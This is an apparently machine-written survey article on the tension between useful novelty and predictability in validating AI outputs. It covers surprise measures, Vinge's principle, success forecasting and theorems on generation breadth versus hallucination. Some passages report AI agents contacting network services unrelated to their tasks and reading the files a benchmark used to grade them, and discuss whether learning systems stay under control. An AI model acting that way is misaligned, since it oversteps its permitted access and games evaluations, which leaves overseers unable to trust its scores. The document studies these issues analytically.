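# The tradeoff between useful novelty and predictability in validating capable AI

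## What useful novelty, predictability and validation mean

In May 2026 an AI model at OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that "perhaps most experts" had believed it. A capable system can be most useful when it tells people something they did not already believe, but the easiest way for them to check an answer is to compare it with what they already believe. For example, someone can quickly accept a calculator's answer if it agrees with their rough estimate, but if the two disagree, one of them is wrong and the estimate alone can't show which.

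A *validator* is the person, institution or program that decides whether to accept an output, such as a journal referee, a drug regulator or a test suite that blocks faulty code. *Validity* is whether the output meets a stated standard, such as correctness or safety. The standard matters because a drug candidate can bind its target as intended and still poison patients. Often an output must meet several standards at once. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, gives the example of the structure of DNA, for which a model had to satisfy criteria from several specialties.

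### Novelty, usefulness and surprise

*Useful novelty* means an output that is new to its users and also correct or valuable to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists who define creativity usually require both newness and some kind of value, which they variously call usefulness, effectiveness or fitness for the task. An output can easily meet only one of these conditions. For example, a string of 64 random letters is almost certainly new but useless, and the correct total of a column of figures is useful but entirely expected.

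The words "to its users" matter because an output can be new to one person and familiar to another. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished what is new to the individual who produced it from what is new in all of human history, and *Creative Priming* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) explicitly includes in its definition the set of things an output is compared with, which can be everything in the historical record or only what one person knows. For a validator, the relevant set is usually what the users know. A technique that number theorists have used for decades can be new to the geometer who has to decide whether to trust it.

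*Surprise* is how improbable an output was to a given observer before it appeared. In information theory, surprise in bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the observer gave that output. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise, and an outcome the observer gave a 1 in 1,024 chance has 10.

The number of bits a result carries depends on how likely the reader thought it was. Suppose one mathematician gives a conjecture even odds, and another thinks there is one chance in 64 that it is false. News of a counterexample carries 1 bit for the first and 6 for the second. Timothy Gowers, who wrote with Alon and colleagues, said that the hint "look for a counterexample" might nominally count as one bit, but that he had been so sure of the conjecture that it would have carried more for him. The AI system also has its own probabilities, and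 it may have been very likely to generate an output that its users would have given almost no chance.

The formula does not track how surprised people say they are. *Making sense of surprise* recounts an experiment in which participants read about Erik, a runner with two laps of a race to go. Some read that he was second behind a lone leader, with everyone else far back, and gave him an average 37.4% chance of winning. Others read that the whole field was still bunched together, and gave him 14.1%. The first group still rated a win as slightly more surprising, at 4.16 against 3.96 on a five-point scale. The measure also depends on how finely one describes the outcome. Any particular sequence of 64 coin flips carries 64 bits, yet an observer who expected "some meaningless sequence" has learned nothing. A validator usually cares about surprise at the coarse description (the conjecture is false,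 the drug works), not at the exact wording.

Researchers disagree about whether surprise belongs in the definition of creativity at all. *Creative Priming* makes do with two quantities, the distance of a response from a reference set and its quality. An AI benchmark, *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025), scores usefulness, originality and surprise separately. Simonton's argument for the third is the one that bears most on validators. Let *p* be the probability that a person would come up with an idea, *u* its eventual usefulness, and *v* how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand, each between 0 and 1. Simonton defines creativity as

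c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

so that an idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. A zero in any factor gives zero overall. An ingenious perpetual motion machine scores nothing because it cannot work, and the textbook solution to a textbook problem scores nothing because everyone knew that it would. Drop *v*, and an expert's routine answer looks the same as a lucky guess, since both came readily and both were right. A validator who sees only the answer is in exactly that position.

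Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019), in *Creative Outcome as Implausible Utility*, distinguish surprise that anyone proposed an idea from surprise that it worked. Either can occur without the other. A machine that violates the conservation of energy may be highly original, but any physicist can say at once that it will fail. Fermat's Last Theorem was a familiar statement, but until the 1990s nobody could be sure that it was true. The same distinction applies to predicting what an AI system will do. *Predictability of output* is how well an observer can say in advance what the system will produce, and *predictability of validity* is how well they can say in advance whether that output will be valid.

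Tsao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the implausible ideas are worth testing. They represent an assessor's opinion of an idea as a bell curve over its possible usefulness, centred on a best guess, with a spread that represents uncertainty. Testing the idea replaces the old curve with a new one. The amount learned is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far a belief has moved. It grows with the square of the shift in the best guess but only with the logarithm of the reduction in spread. By their formula, a test that moves the best guess by three times the original spread without changing the spread yields 4.5 units of learning, while one that confirms the guess and halves the spread yields about 0.32. Since they define creative value as usefulness multiplied by learning, the ideas that score highest are useful ones that a competent assessor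 would have rated poorly before the test.

### Surprising results and unexplainable ones

Surprising results differ in whether they follow from what people already accept. Morgan (2005) made this distinction in *Experiments versus models* by comparing mathematical models in economics with laboratory experiments. A model's results may surprise the economists who built it, but they can always trace those results back to the assumptions they put in. People in an experiment can behave in ways that no assumption covered. For example, subjects kept cooperating in prisoner's dilemma games, where each player does better by defecting. Experimenters at first suspected an artefact of the design, but after many replications with small variations they came to treat the cooperation as a real phenomenon that needed explaining. Morgan says such results *confound*, meaning they are "both surprising and unexplainable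 within the given realm of theory".

French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, think this gives too little credit to reasoning. They take up Wittgenstein's remark that surprise at the end of a proof only shows that one has not understood it yet. Losing track of a long argument can't be the only cause of such surprise, because short arguments can surprise people too. Einstein's derivation of E = mc² took three pages. Galileo needed no new observation to undermine Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster. If a light ball is tied to a heavy one, Aristotle's view implies that the pair falls faster than the heavy ball alone, because it is heavier, and also slower, because the light ball drags. French and Murphy argue that whether a result counts as unexplainable depends heavily on what one includes in the "given" theory. Currie (2017), in *The Argument from Surprise*,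 likewise finds two sources of surprise in science, new observations and bringing together things already known.

A derivation can be as disruptive as an experiment, but Morgan's distinction still matters for checking. A validator can follow a surprising derivation line by line back to its premises, and then only the premises are open to dispute. People have disputed Galileo's premises, for example. An Aristotelian could reply that two balls tied together are one heavier object. A confounding observation can't be traced back to premises in this way, so the validator needs more observations.

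### Three moments of checking

A validator can check before the output exists, after it exists but before anyone relies on it, or after it is used. Before the output exists, the validator can examine only the system, its past record and the kind of question it faces. Once the output exists, the validator can read the proof, run the code in an isolated environment or test the compound on cells. After use, the validator can examine the consequences. Simonton makes a related distinction between testing an idea directly against the world and testing it against an internal picture of the world, as in a thought experiment. Scientists often do the internal test first to choose which ideas to test directly.

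The complaint that users "cannot verify the output in advance" can mean two things, and the first does not imply the second. It can mean that nobody knows, before the system answers, whether the answer will be right. This is true whenever people ask a question they cannot answer themselves, and it need not do harm. For example, outside mathematicians checked the unit distance proof before OpenAI (2026) announced it. The complaint can also mean that, even after seeing the answer, nobody can tell whether it is right except by acting on it, as with a claim about what a new drug does over thirty years of daily use.

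Sometimes the only way to test a proposal is to act on it. Tsao and colleagues illustrate their theory with a hunt for treasure hidden in one of six bins, where testing a proposed bin means opening it. This hardly matters with bins, since opening the wrong one takes only a few seconds, but it matters a great deal when the act is expensive or irreversible.

Usefulness can also take longer to establish than correctness. After the first laser worked in 1960, many people regarded it as an invention without an application, and its importance for fibre-optic communication became clear only in the 1970s. A validator in 1960 could have confirmed that the laser worked, but not how useful it would become.

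### False acceptance and false rejection

*False acceptance* is accepting an invalid output, and *false rejection* is rejecting a valid one. Tsao and colleagues trace both to "bad tests", which leave so much uncertainty that the best guess afterwards may be the opposite of the truth. Their examples show that specialists' initial disbelief doesn't reliably show that an idea is invalid. Specialists disbelieved Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift when it appeared in 1912, but decades of evidence proved them wrong, so rejecting the theory because they found it implausible would have been a false rejection. They also disbelieved cold fusion, and tests in laboratories around the world proved them right.

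A validator can avoid all false acceptances by rejecting everything. A less extreme policy is to reject only unexpected answers. Suppose a system returns 100 answers, of which 90 match what its users already believed and 4 of the other 10 are valid. A validator who rejects all 10 avoids six false acceptances but makes four false rejections. Those four were the only valid answers that users did not already believe. The 90 expected answers contain no useful novelty, though they may still save labour, which for many purposes is reason enough to run the system.

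False rejections are also harder to notice. An invalid output that gets through goes into use, where it may visibly fail. Nobody uses a rejected output, so nobody may ever find out that it was valid. Even when people do recognize a neglected idea, it can take a long time. Scientists took more than a third of a century to fully appreciate Mendel's laws of heredity. How a validator should weigh the two errors depends on the consequences of each, so the right balance for a film recommendation differs from the right balance for a drug dose.

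### Is there a tradeoff?

A system that produces useful novelty loses some predictability by definition, since an output that surprises an observer is one that the observer did not predict. It might also lose validity, and Simonton offers one reason to think so. Because the three factors multiply, most ideas score close to zero, and a scientist who wants more creative ideas has to risk proportionately more uncreative ones. But that argument concerns people who cannot tell beforehand which of their ideas will work. It might not apply to a system that has better grounds for its answers than its users have.

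Someone who cannot predict a system's output may still be able to predict its quality. A club chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but can still be confident that it will be good. This is related to what AI theorists call Vinge's principle, which says that one must usually judge a smarter agent's design without knowing its exact choices. It remains an open question whether users who get more useful novelty from a system must also become less able to predict whether its output is valid. Where they do, it is also unclear how much they can compensate by checking the output before relying on it.

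## Predicting whether a system succeeds without predicting what it does

Vinge's principle holds that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact choices of more intelligent ones. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online encyclopedia, explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a club player called Bob could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, he could make those moves himself and play as well as Deep Blue. He can't play that well, so he can't predict every move. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked that writers have this problem whenever they imagine minds greater than their own.

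The argument shows only that Bob can't predict every move. He may correctly guess many of them, such as obvious recaptures, and still lose because of the few he gets wrong. The argument also depends on Bob being able to do whatever he predicts. Anyone can move a chess piece, but someone who correctly predicts that a surgeon will stitch an artery may be unable to stitch one. The principle therefore applies more to choices than to skilled performance.

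In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict its decisions better than chance.

### Surer of the result, less sure of the move

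As people become more confident that a chess program is strong, they become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this state *Vingean uncertainty*. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", when one is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. Yudkowsky would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. The belief changes only his forecast of the result, making him think Kasparov is more likely to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but expects to arrive.

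Yudkowsky also compares a strong player with a machine that picks its moves at random, using the same probabilities an observer would give to the strong player's moves. If the observer gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, any move by either player carries about 4.3 bits of surprise. The observer still expects the strong player to win and the machine to lose, because the observer knows that the strong player chooses moves because they lead to wins. Forecasts of single moves don't include that information.

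Knowing whether a system is competent also changes what a surprising move means. Professional players thought AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was making mistakes when it was playing very well. According to a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, someone who expects move X and sees AlphaGo play Y should conclude that X was worse than it looked, or Y better. An unexpected move by the random machine is probably a blunder. A validator therefore needs a separate reason to think the system is competent before treating an unexpected answer as a good sign.

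### Limits of the principle

A reader of the Arbital article objected that a person with pencil and paper could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and so predict every move. That is true given enough time, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who took one second over each would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Abram Demski's essay *Vingean agency* answers the objection well by explaining that such unpredictability depends on the observer as well as the system. If Bob learns to calculate more than Alice does, he can predict what she will do and no longer has to reason from her goals. A validator can avoid the hand calculation by running a second copy of the program in isolation, but this is checking the output after producing it rather than forecasting it.

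Some domains are too simple for the principle to apply. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but containable in the wider world, since the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently capable agent might not stay within the game, because the computer that runs it is part of the physical world. Strange output is weak evidence of intelligence, since, as he notes, a system can be unpredictable without being smarter than people, for example because it searches among options they find hard to think about.

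People can also rule out some of what a system might do. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) define two degrees of predictability for a system that always picks the option it expects to be best. The system is weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one option, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

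In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each works in the patients it has seen. It must then treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that fit all the earlier data equally well. Under one model, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who has seen only past decisions and results can't tell which model the system uses, or therefore which treatment it will choose. By their formula, the observer could rule out a treatment here only if more than half of the earlier patients had that blood pressure, and only 40% did. If the system learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

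### Knowing the goal and recognising success

The passenger can predict that they will reach the airport because the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. The passenger must also be able to recognise an airport. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a thermostat meets similar conditions. Anyone can predict that the room will be about 20°C, even though nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This kind of prediction requires a known target and a mechanism that reliably steers towards it, but the system doesn't have to be smarter than the observer.

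An observer can know a system's goal and still fail to recognise progress towards it. People watching AlphaGo expected a strong player to have more visible territory early in the game. AlphaGo's only goal was to win, and it did so without an early lead in territory. A validator who tested for early territory would have rejected winning play.

Sometimes people would not recognise a solution when they see it. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. That person might understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but would not know the physics behind the air conditioner. Without an explanation, they would have to switch one on to find out whether it cools the house.

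A system can also succeed as predicted while causing harmful side effects. In chess, only the result matters, so predicting it is enough. But you can predict that a friend will reach the airport without knowing whether they will run red lights on the way. Yampolskiy argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable outcome and that most of them are unsafe or otherwise undesirable.

This already happens with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. *AgentSpy* (2026) found that some agents contacted network services unrelated to their test tasks. In six tasks, agents running one model read the files that the benchmark used to grade them. A score that records only whether the final answer passed would not reveal this behavior, and an average would not show how bad the worst failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures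 are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task.

A validator can widen the standard so that success means arriving safely and legally. That helps with side effects that someone has thought to list and can observe, but some harms don't show up in success rates. Suppose 60% of patients do well on an old treatment and 80% on a new one. These rates are consistent with the new treatment harming nobody, or with it harming up to 20% of patients, who would have done well on the old one. Bellot and colleagues prove a related result about an AI system's own model of its decisions. Observers can use the system's behaviour to put limits on how much harm that model predicts, but not to determine whether the decisions are fair between groups according to that model.

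### Measuring how predictable success is

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou and colleagues propose forecasting whether an output will be good without forecasting the output itself. For example, a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech may want to be surprised by the wording but would like to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid giving offence and help sell the product.

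The framework uses two main quantities. *Expected validity* is how good the outputs are on average, across the requests and users in question. *Unpredictability* is the lowest average penalty that any forecaster from a limited family can achieve when predicting the validity of each output. In simplified notation,

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], taken over all forecasters p̂ in the family F_b

where v is the validity that the output turns out to have, S is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, and b is the forecasters' budget of data, computing time or other resources. One common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0.

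Limiting the forecaster's budget answers the pencil-and-paper objection. A forecaster with unlimited resources could perfectly predict any deterministic system, so predictability is only useful relative to the resources real forecasters have. Genuine randomness limits forecasts at any budget. If something happens at random 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

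Zhou and colleagues illustrate the framework with six self-driving cars, labelled A to F, which all have an expected validity of 62.5%. Car A's performance depends on how winding the road is, B's depends on fog, and C's and D's depend on both. E and F follow no simple pattern. For simplicity, suppose that every trip either succeeds or fails, and that A always succeeds on the straighter roads and always fails on the others. A forecaster who knows only the average predicts a 62.5% chance of success for every trip and gets a Brier score of about 0.234 for any of the cars. A forecaster who also knows how winding each road is gets a perfect 0 for A but does no better for E. A's owner can therefore avoid failed trips by using the car only on the straighter roads, while E's owner has to accept a 37.5% chance of failure on every trip.

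The straight roads are A's *validity envelope*, the conditions under which people can forecast that it will work. Formally, the envelope is the largest set of conditions in which the forecast validity is at least ω and the forecaster's average penalty is at most σ. If these thresholds are strict, E has no envelope, even though five in eight of its trips succeed. The forecaster must be able to identify the set beforehand, since otherwise someone could collect E's successful trips afterwards and call those its envelope.

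Forecasters of this kind work to some extent on real systems. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, versions of the language model GPT-3 had to put messy data into a standard format, and a small separate model estimated beforehand whether GPT-3 would succeed. Refusing the tasks with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on the remaining ones, a large improvement that still left nearly a third of the answers wrong.

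*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how demanding tasks are and uses the ratings to forecast success on tasks and benchmarks new to the forecaster. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) forecasts whether agents will solve software problems, using only what is known about each problem before the agent starts. Its forecaster ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time. This is comparable with systems that monitor the agent as it works, so monitoring may add less than one would expect. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues similarly found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) that agents' estimates of their own success tended to separate successes from failures better before a task than in a review afterwards, though the differences were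 not always significant.

These forecasts depend heavily on how difficult a task looks. For a famous open problem, a forecaster trained on difficulty will nearly always predict failure. That prediction will nearly always be right, but it will be wrong in the most important case, when the system solves the problem.

### Why predictability is not enough

A car that fails on every trip is perfectly predictable. The forecast "it will fail" is always right, so Q is 0, the same as for a car that never fails. Choosing systems by predictability alone could therefore mean choosing a useless one. Zhou and colleagues instead look for systems whose predictability could not improve without some loss of expected validity, and vice versa. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition between AI agents on navigation tasks, for example, an entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru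 but much harder to predict, so a cautious user might prefer Juohmaru.

Making a system simple does not guarantee that we can predict when it will be right. An image classifier that labels every picture "cat" has completely predictable output, but predicting when the label is correct requires knowing which pictures show cats, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

Zhou and colleagues go further, arguing that AI developers should put predictability before performance. People need to know where a system fails to keep it out of those situations, and liability for harm often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take a similar view from aviation and nuclear engineering, where an expected failure is better than a rarer, unexpected one. They tested 15 models released over about two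 years and found that reliability had improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but should not act unsupervised.

The case for putting predictability first is much weaker when failures do little harm and a rare success is valuable. Suppose two systems work on a list of open mathematical problems, each with a 2% success rate. One always solves the same 2% of the problems and never solves the others. The other has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. After 200 attempts at a given problem, the erratic system has about a 98% chance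 (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of at least one success. The consistent system still solves only 2% of the problems, so it is far less valuable, even though it is easier to predict once someone has found out which problems it can solve.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated attempts by one system may all fail for the same reason. It also assumes that someone can easily find the one good proof among 200 attempts and that the failures do no harm. The assumption about harm fails for driving, where 199 crashes would be unacceptable even if one drive went well. Where the assumptions hold, a user can predict that the batch will probably contain a proof without predicting which attempt will produce it, so the unpredictability of each attempt matters little. Similarly, for open-ended creative work, Rabanser and colleagues let users exclude from the reliability score whether an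 agent takes the same route each time.

### Novelty and control inside a mind

The passenger's forecast also assumes that the driver will keep wanting to reach the airport throughout the journey. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that people can make the equivalent assumption about an AI system that they want because it will come to understand things they don't. To gain that understanding, the system has to acquire ideas that are new to it too. Some new ideas change little else in a mind, as when it learns a new word, but others change how the mind works in general. For example, a mind might acquire a habit of investigating boundaries and then apply it to many subjects. Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody understands how this kind of novelty relates to control within a mind, or what determines a mind's effects on the world.

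AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose moves no human fully understands, is manageable because it only plays a narrow kind of game. Scientific research has no such limits fixed in advance. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that people could make a system safe by isolating particular ideas inside it, since the rest of the system might reconstruct them. Ideas can be harmless separately but dangerous together, such as the pieces of knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon from junk in a garage.

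This argument shows only that people lack a reason to be confident that a system which learns something new will stay under control, not that it will escape. The worry is smaller for a language model with fixed parameters, which can produce a theorem that is new to its users without being permanently changed by it, so its past record remains relevant to the next question. It is greater for a system that keeps learning or designs its own successor, because the record may describe a system that has since changed or been replaced. Bellot and colleagues show that if observers can assume nothing about how a system's actual goal relates to the one they measured, they can infer nothing from its past behaviour about what it will choose in a new situation.

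## Theorems on breadth of output and validity

An AI system can avoid errors by producing a very narrow range of outputs. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model". It never produces a falsehood, but nobody could learn anything from it. *Breadth* is how much of the range of valid outputs a system can produce. A system that produces only a narrow part of that range shows *mode collapse*. A *hallucination* is a plausible output that is false or invalid. Several theorems concern whether a system that learns from examples can avoid both mode collapse and hallucination.

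### Generating from an unknown language

Most of these theorems build on a game from *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). In this game a *language* is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements of arithmetic. The two players, an adversary and a program, both know a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly chooses a language K from the list and shows the program one string from K at each step, in any order, but must eventually show every string in K. After each example, the program outputs a string that the adversary has not yet shown, and nobody tells it whether that string belongs to K. The program succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, it outputs only new strings from K.

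The program can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, such as L₇, but it can't check whether a string belongs to K, because it doesn't know where K is on the list. In the 1960s Mark Gold studied a harder game in which the program must name K, and proved that for some lists, even simple ones, no program can always do this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every list. For example, suppose every candidate is an infinite sequence of equally spaced whole numbers. A program that has seen 10 and 13 can't yet work out the spacing or the starting point, but 16, 19 and 22 must belong to K.

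Harder lists need a cleverer method. Suppose that L₁ contains all the positive whole numbers, and every later Lₙ contains the numbers from 1 to n and the multiples of 2ⁿ. L₂, for example, contains 1, 2 and the multiples of 4. The obvious strategy of assuming that K is L₁ until an example contradicts this can fail, because L₁ contains every number and so no example will ever contradict it. If K is really L₅, the program could output invalid numbers such as 6 and 7 forever.

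Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by preferring smaller languages. At step t it considers the first t languages on the list and discards any that lack an example seen so far. From the rest, it keeps each language that lies entirely inside every remaining language before it on the list. The languages it keeps form a chain, each inside the one before. The algorithm then outputs the first unseen string from the last language in the chain. If K is L₅, the game could begin like this:

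| Step | Example shown | Last language in the chain | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | L₁ | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | L₂ | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | L₃ | 8 | no |
| 4 | 4 | L₄ | 16 | no |
| 5 | 5 | L₅ | 32 | yes |
| 6 | 32 | L₅ | 64 | yes |

The algorithm makes no more errors after step 4. It always stops making errors eventually, because only finitely many languages come before K on the list. If one of them doesn't contain all of K, the adversary must eventually show a string that it lacks, and the algorithm then discards that language. Once all such languages have been discarded, every remaining language before K contains K, so K stays in the chain. The last language in the chain is then either K or a language contained in K, so everything in it is valid.

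The program can't tell when it has reached this point. After seeing the numbers from 1 to 5, it can't tell whether 6 is valid, and neither could a user with the same information. The theorem guarantees that errors will stop but doesn't let anyone predict whether the next output is valid. If the list of languages is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can calculate beforehand how many examples a program needs. If the list contained only L₁ to L₅, for example, the program could safely output multiples of 32 from the start, since they belong to all five languages.

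Preferring smaller languages also narrows the output. Suppose K is L₁ and the adversary counts upwards. At step t the examples still fit Lₜ, so the algorithm outputs 2ᵗ. Its outputs 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are all valid, but they include only 19 of the first million numbers.

### When full breadth is impossible

Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a generator could eventually produce everything in K and nothing else. In their main setting, the examples are independent draws from a probability distribution that assigns positive probability to every string in K and to no others. A generator is *consistent* if, as the number of examples grows, the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen falls to zero. It has *breadth* if the probability that it can output every unseen string in K rises to one.

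They proved that if Gold's naming problem is unsolvable for a list, no generator of a very general kind can achieve both breadth and validity on that list. The proof requires that a program can decide whether the generator can output a given string. This is true of any system that builds text one piece at a time with finite computation per piece, including today's language models. Later proofs by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, removed this requirement for lists that violate a variant of the condition for naming K.

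The list of powers of two shows why full breadth fails when an adversary chooses the order of the examples. The adversary starts by counting upwards. Since K might be L₁, the generator must at some point become able to output every remaining number. Suppose this happens when the adversary reaches 100. The adversary then shows only multiples of 2¹⁰⁰, as if K were L₁₀₀, until the generator rules out 101. It then fills in the numbers it skipped until the generator again allows everything, and repeats the process with a larger language. If the generator ever fails to make the expected change, the adversary keeps to the current language and the generator is permanently wrong about it. Otherwise the adversary eventually shows every number, so K is L₁, but the generator has wrongly ruled out valid numbers infinitely many times.

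Some infinite lists don't have this problem. If the candidates are the multiples of 2, the multiples of 4, the multiples of 8 and so on, a program can find the highest power of two that divides every example so far. The program eventually settles on the right power and can then output all of K and nothing else.

Allowing a generator to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help much. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a generator still can't achieve both consistency and this weaker form of breadth on the hard lists if its range of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. But a generator that also sees strings labelled as invalid can achieve consistency and full breadth for every list. In the powers-of-two game, for example, learning that 101 is invalid rules out L₁.

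### How much breadth is possible

A program that can't output all of K may still output much of it. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure breadth by going through K in a fixed order and calculating what share of the first N strings the program ever outputs. The *lower density* is the limit inferior of this share as N grows, which is roughly the lowest level the share keeps returning to. For example, the powers of two have a density of zero among the whole numbers. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that always succeeds at the original game with a lower density of at least 1/8.

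The program in the example could improve on zero by ignoring Lₙ until step 2n. When the adversary counts upwards, the examples then rule out each small language before the program considers it, so the program outputs the next whole number every time and misses almost nothing. However, it can make more early errors. If K is L₅ and the examples arrive in increasing order, the modified program makes five errors instead of two. A general algorithm has to work for every list and every order of examples, which is much harder.

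In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei raised the guarantee to 1/2 and showed that no algorithm can do better. The limit holds even if the program is given K, because the adversary can show about half of the strings before the program outputs them, and those strings no longer count as new. So users may not lose the missing half, since the adversary has already shown it to them. If the program may output nine strings for every example, the corresponding limit is 9/10.

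These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because their requirement is weaker. Kalavasis and colleagues require a generator that can produce all of the unseen strings at a single point in time, while Kleinberg and Wei count everything the program outputs over an infinite run. The guarantee is weaker if the adversary never shows some of K. When the examples make up a share α of K, measured by lower density, the best general guarantee is α/2.

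A program might also gain breadth by continuing to make occasional errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, define a program's hallucination rate β as the long-run share of steps at which its output is invalid, again using the worst level that the share keeps returning to. For every β above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection of languages that some program can generate at rate β but no program can generate at a lower rate. They prove a similar result for every combination of such a rate and a breadth from 0 to 1/2.

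However, these collections are all uncountable, meaning that no list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on could include all their languages. For example, if the adversary could choose any infinite set of whole numbers, it could leave out every number the program outputs, so the program would never be right. There are only countably many computer programs, so a collection is countable if a program defines each of its languages. For countable collections, programs can already reach a breadth of 1/2 with only finitely many errors. The hierarchy of error rates therefore gives little reason to think that ordinary AI systems must hallucinate to gain breadth.

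Panigrahi and colleagues also found a problem with measuring errors per step. A program that repeated the same valid string 99 times for every new invalid string would have a hallucination rate of 1%, but nearly all of its distinct outputs would be wrong. They therefore proved a version of the hierarchy for programs that are not allowed to repeat an output. A validator looking for discoveries also has reason to count distinct outputs, because repeating a correct answer doesn't produce a new discovery.

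Good overall coverage can also hide large gaps, which for a language model might be topics or styles that it almost never produces. A program that outputs every whole number except the k numbers after each 10ᵏ has a density of 1, but its gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, use a stricter measure, *lower Banach density*, which depends on how well the worst-covered region of each size is covered as that size grows.

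When the strings lie along a single line, the best possible local density for a given K can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the other languages on the list, and one generator can achieve the best value for every K at once. This is not always possible when the strings vary along two or more dimensions, even if one ignores regions where valid strings are sparse. A generator that does as well as possible for one language may have to do worse for another, so its designers must decide which languages matter most.

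### Facts that a model cannot work out

The game has no probabilities of error, so it can't tell us how often a real model will be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a numerical bound for *base models*, which are language models that have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not had further training to make them more useful. They assume that the training text contains no errors, since errors in the text would probably make matters worse. The bound is

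err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid plausible strings, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The probability that the model outputs an error is err, and err_iiv is the share of strings the same model misclassifies in the "Is It Valid?" test. Half of the test strings are valid ones, drawn with the frequencies they have in the training text, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The model counts as classifying a string as valid if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|.

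The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to strings above the 1/|E| threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Suppose the model misclassifies 10% of the test strings, there are 364 errors for each valid string, and δ is 0.01. The model must then output errors at least about 18.7% of the time (0.2 − 0.003 − 0.01).

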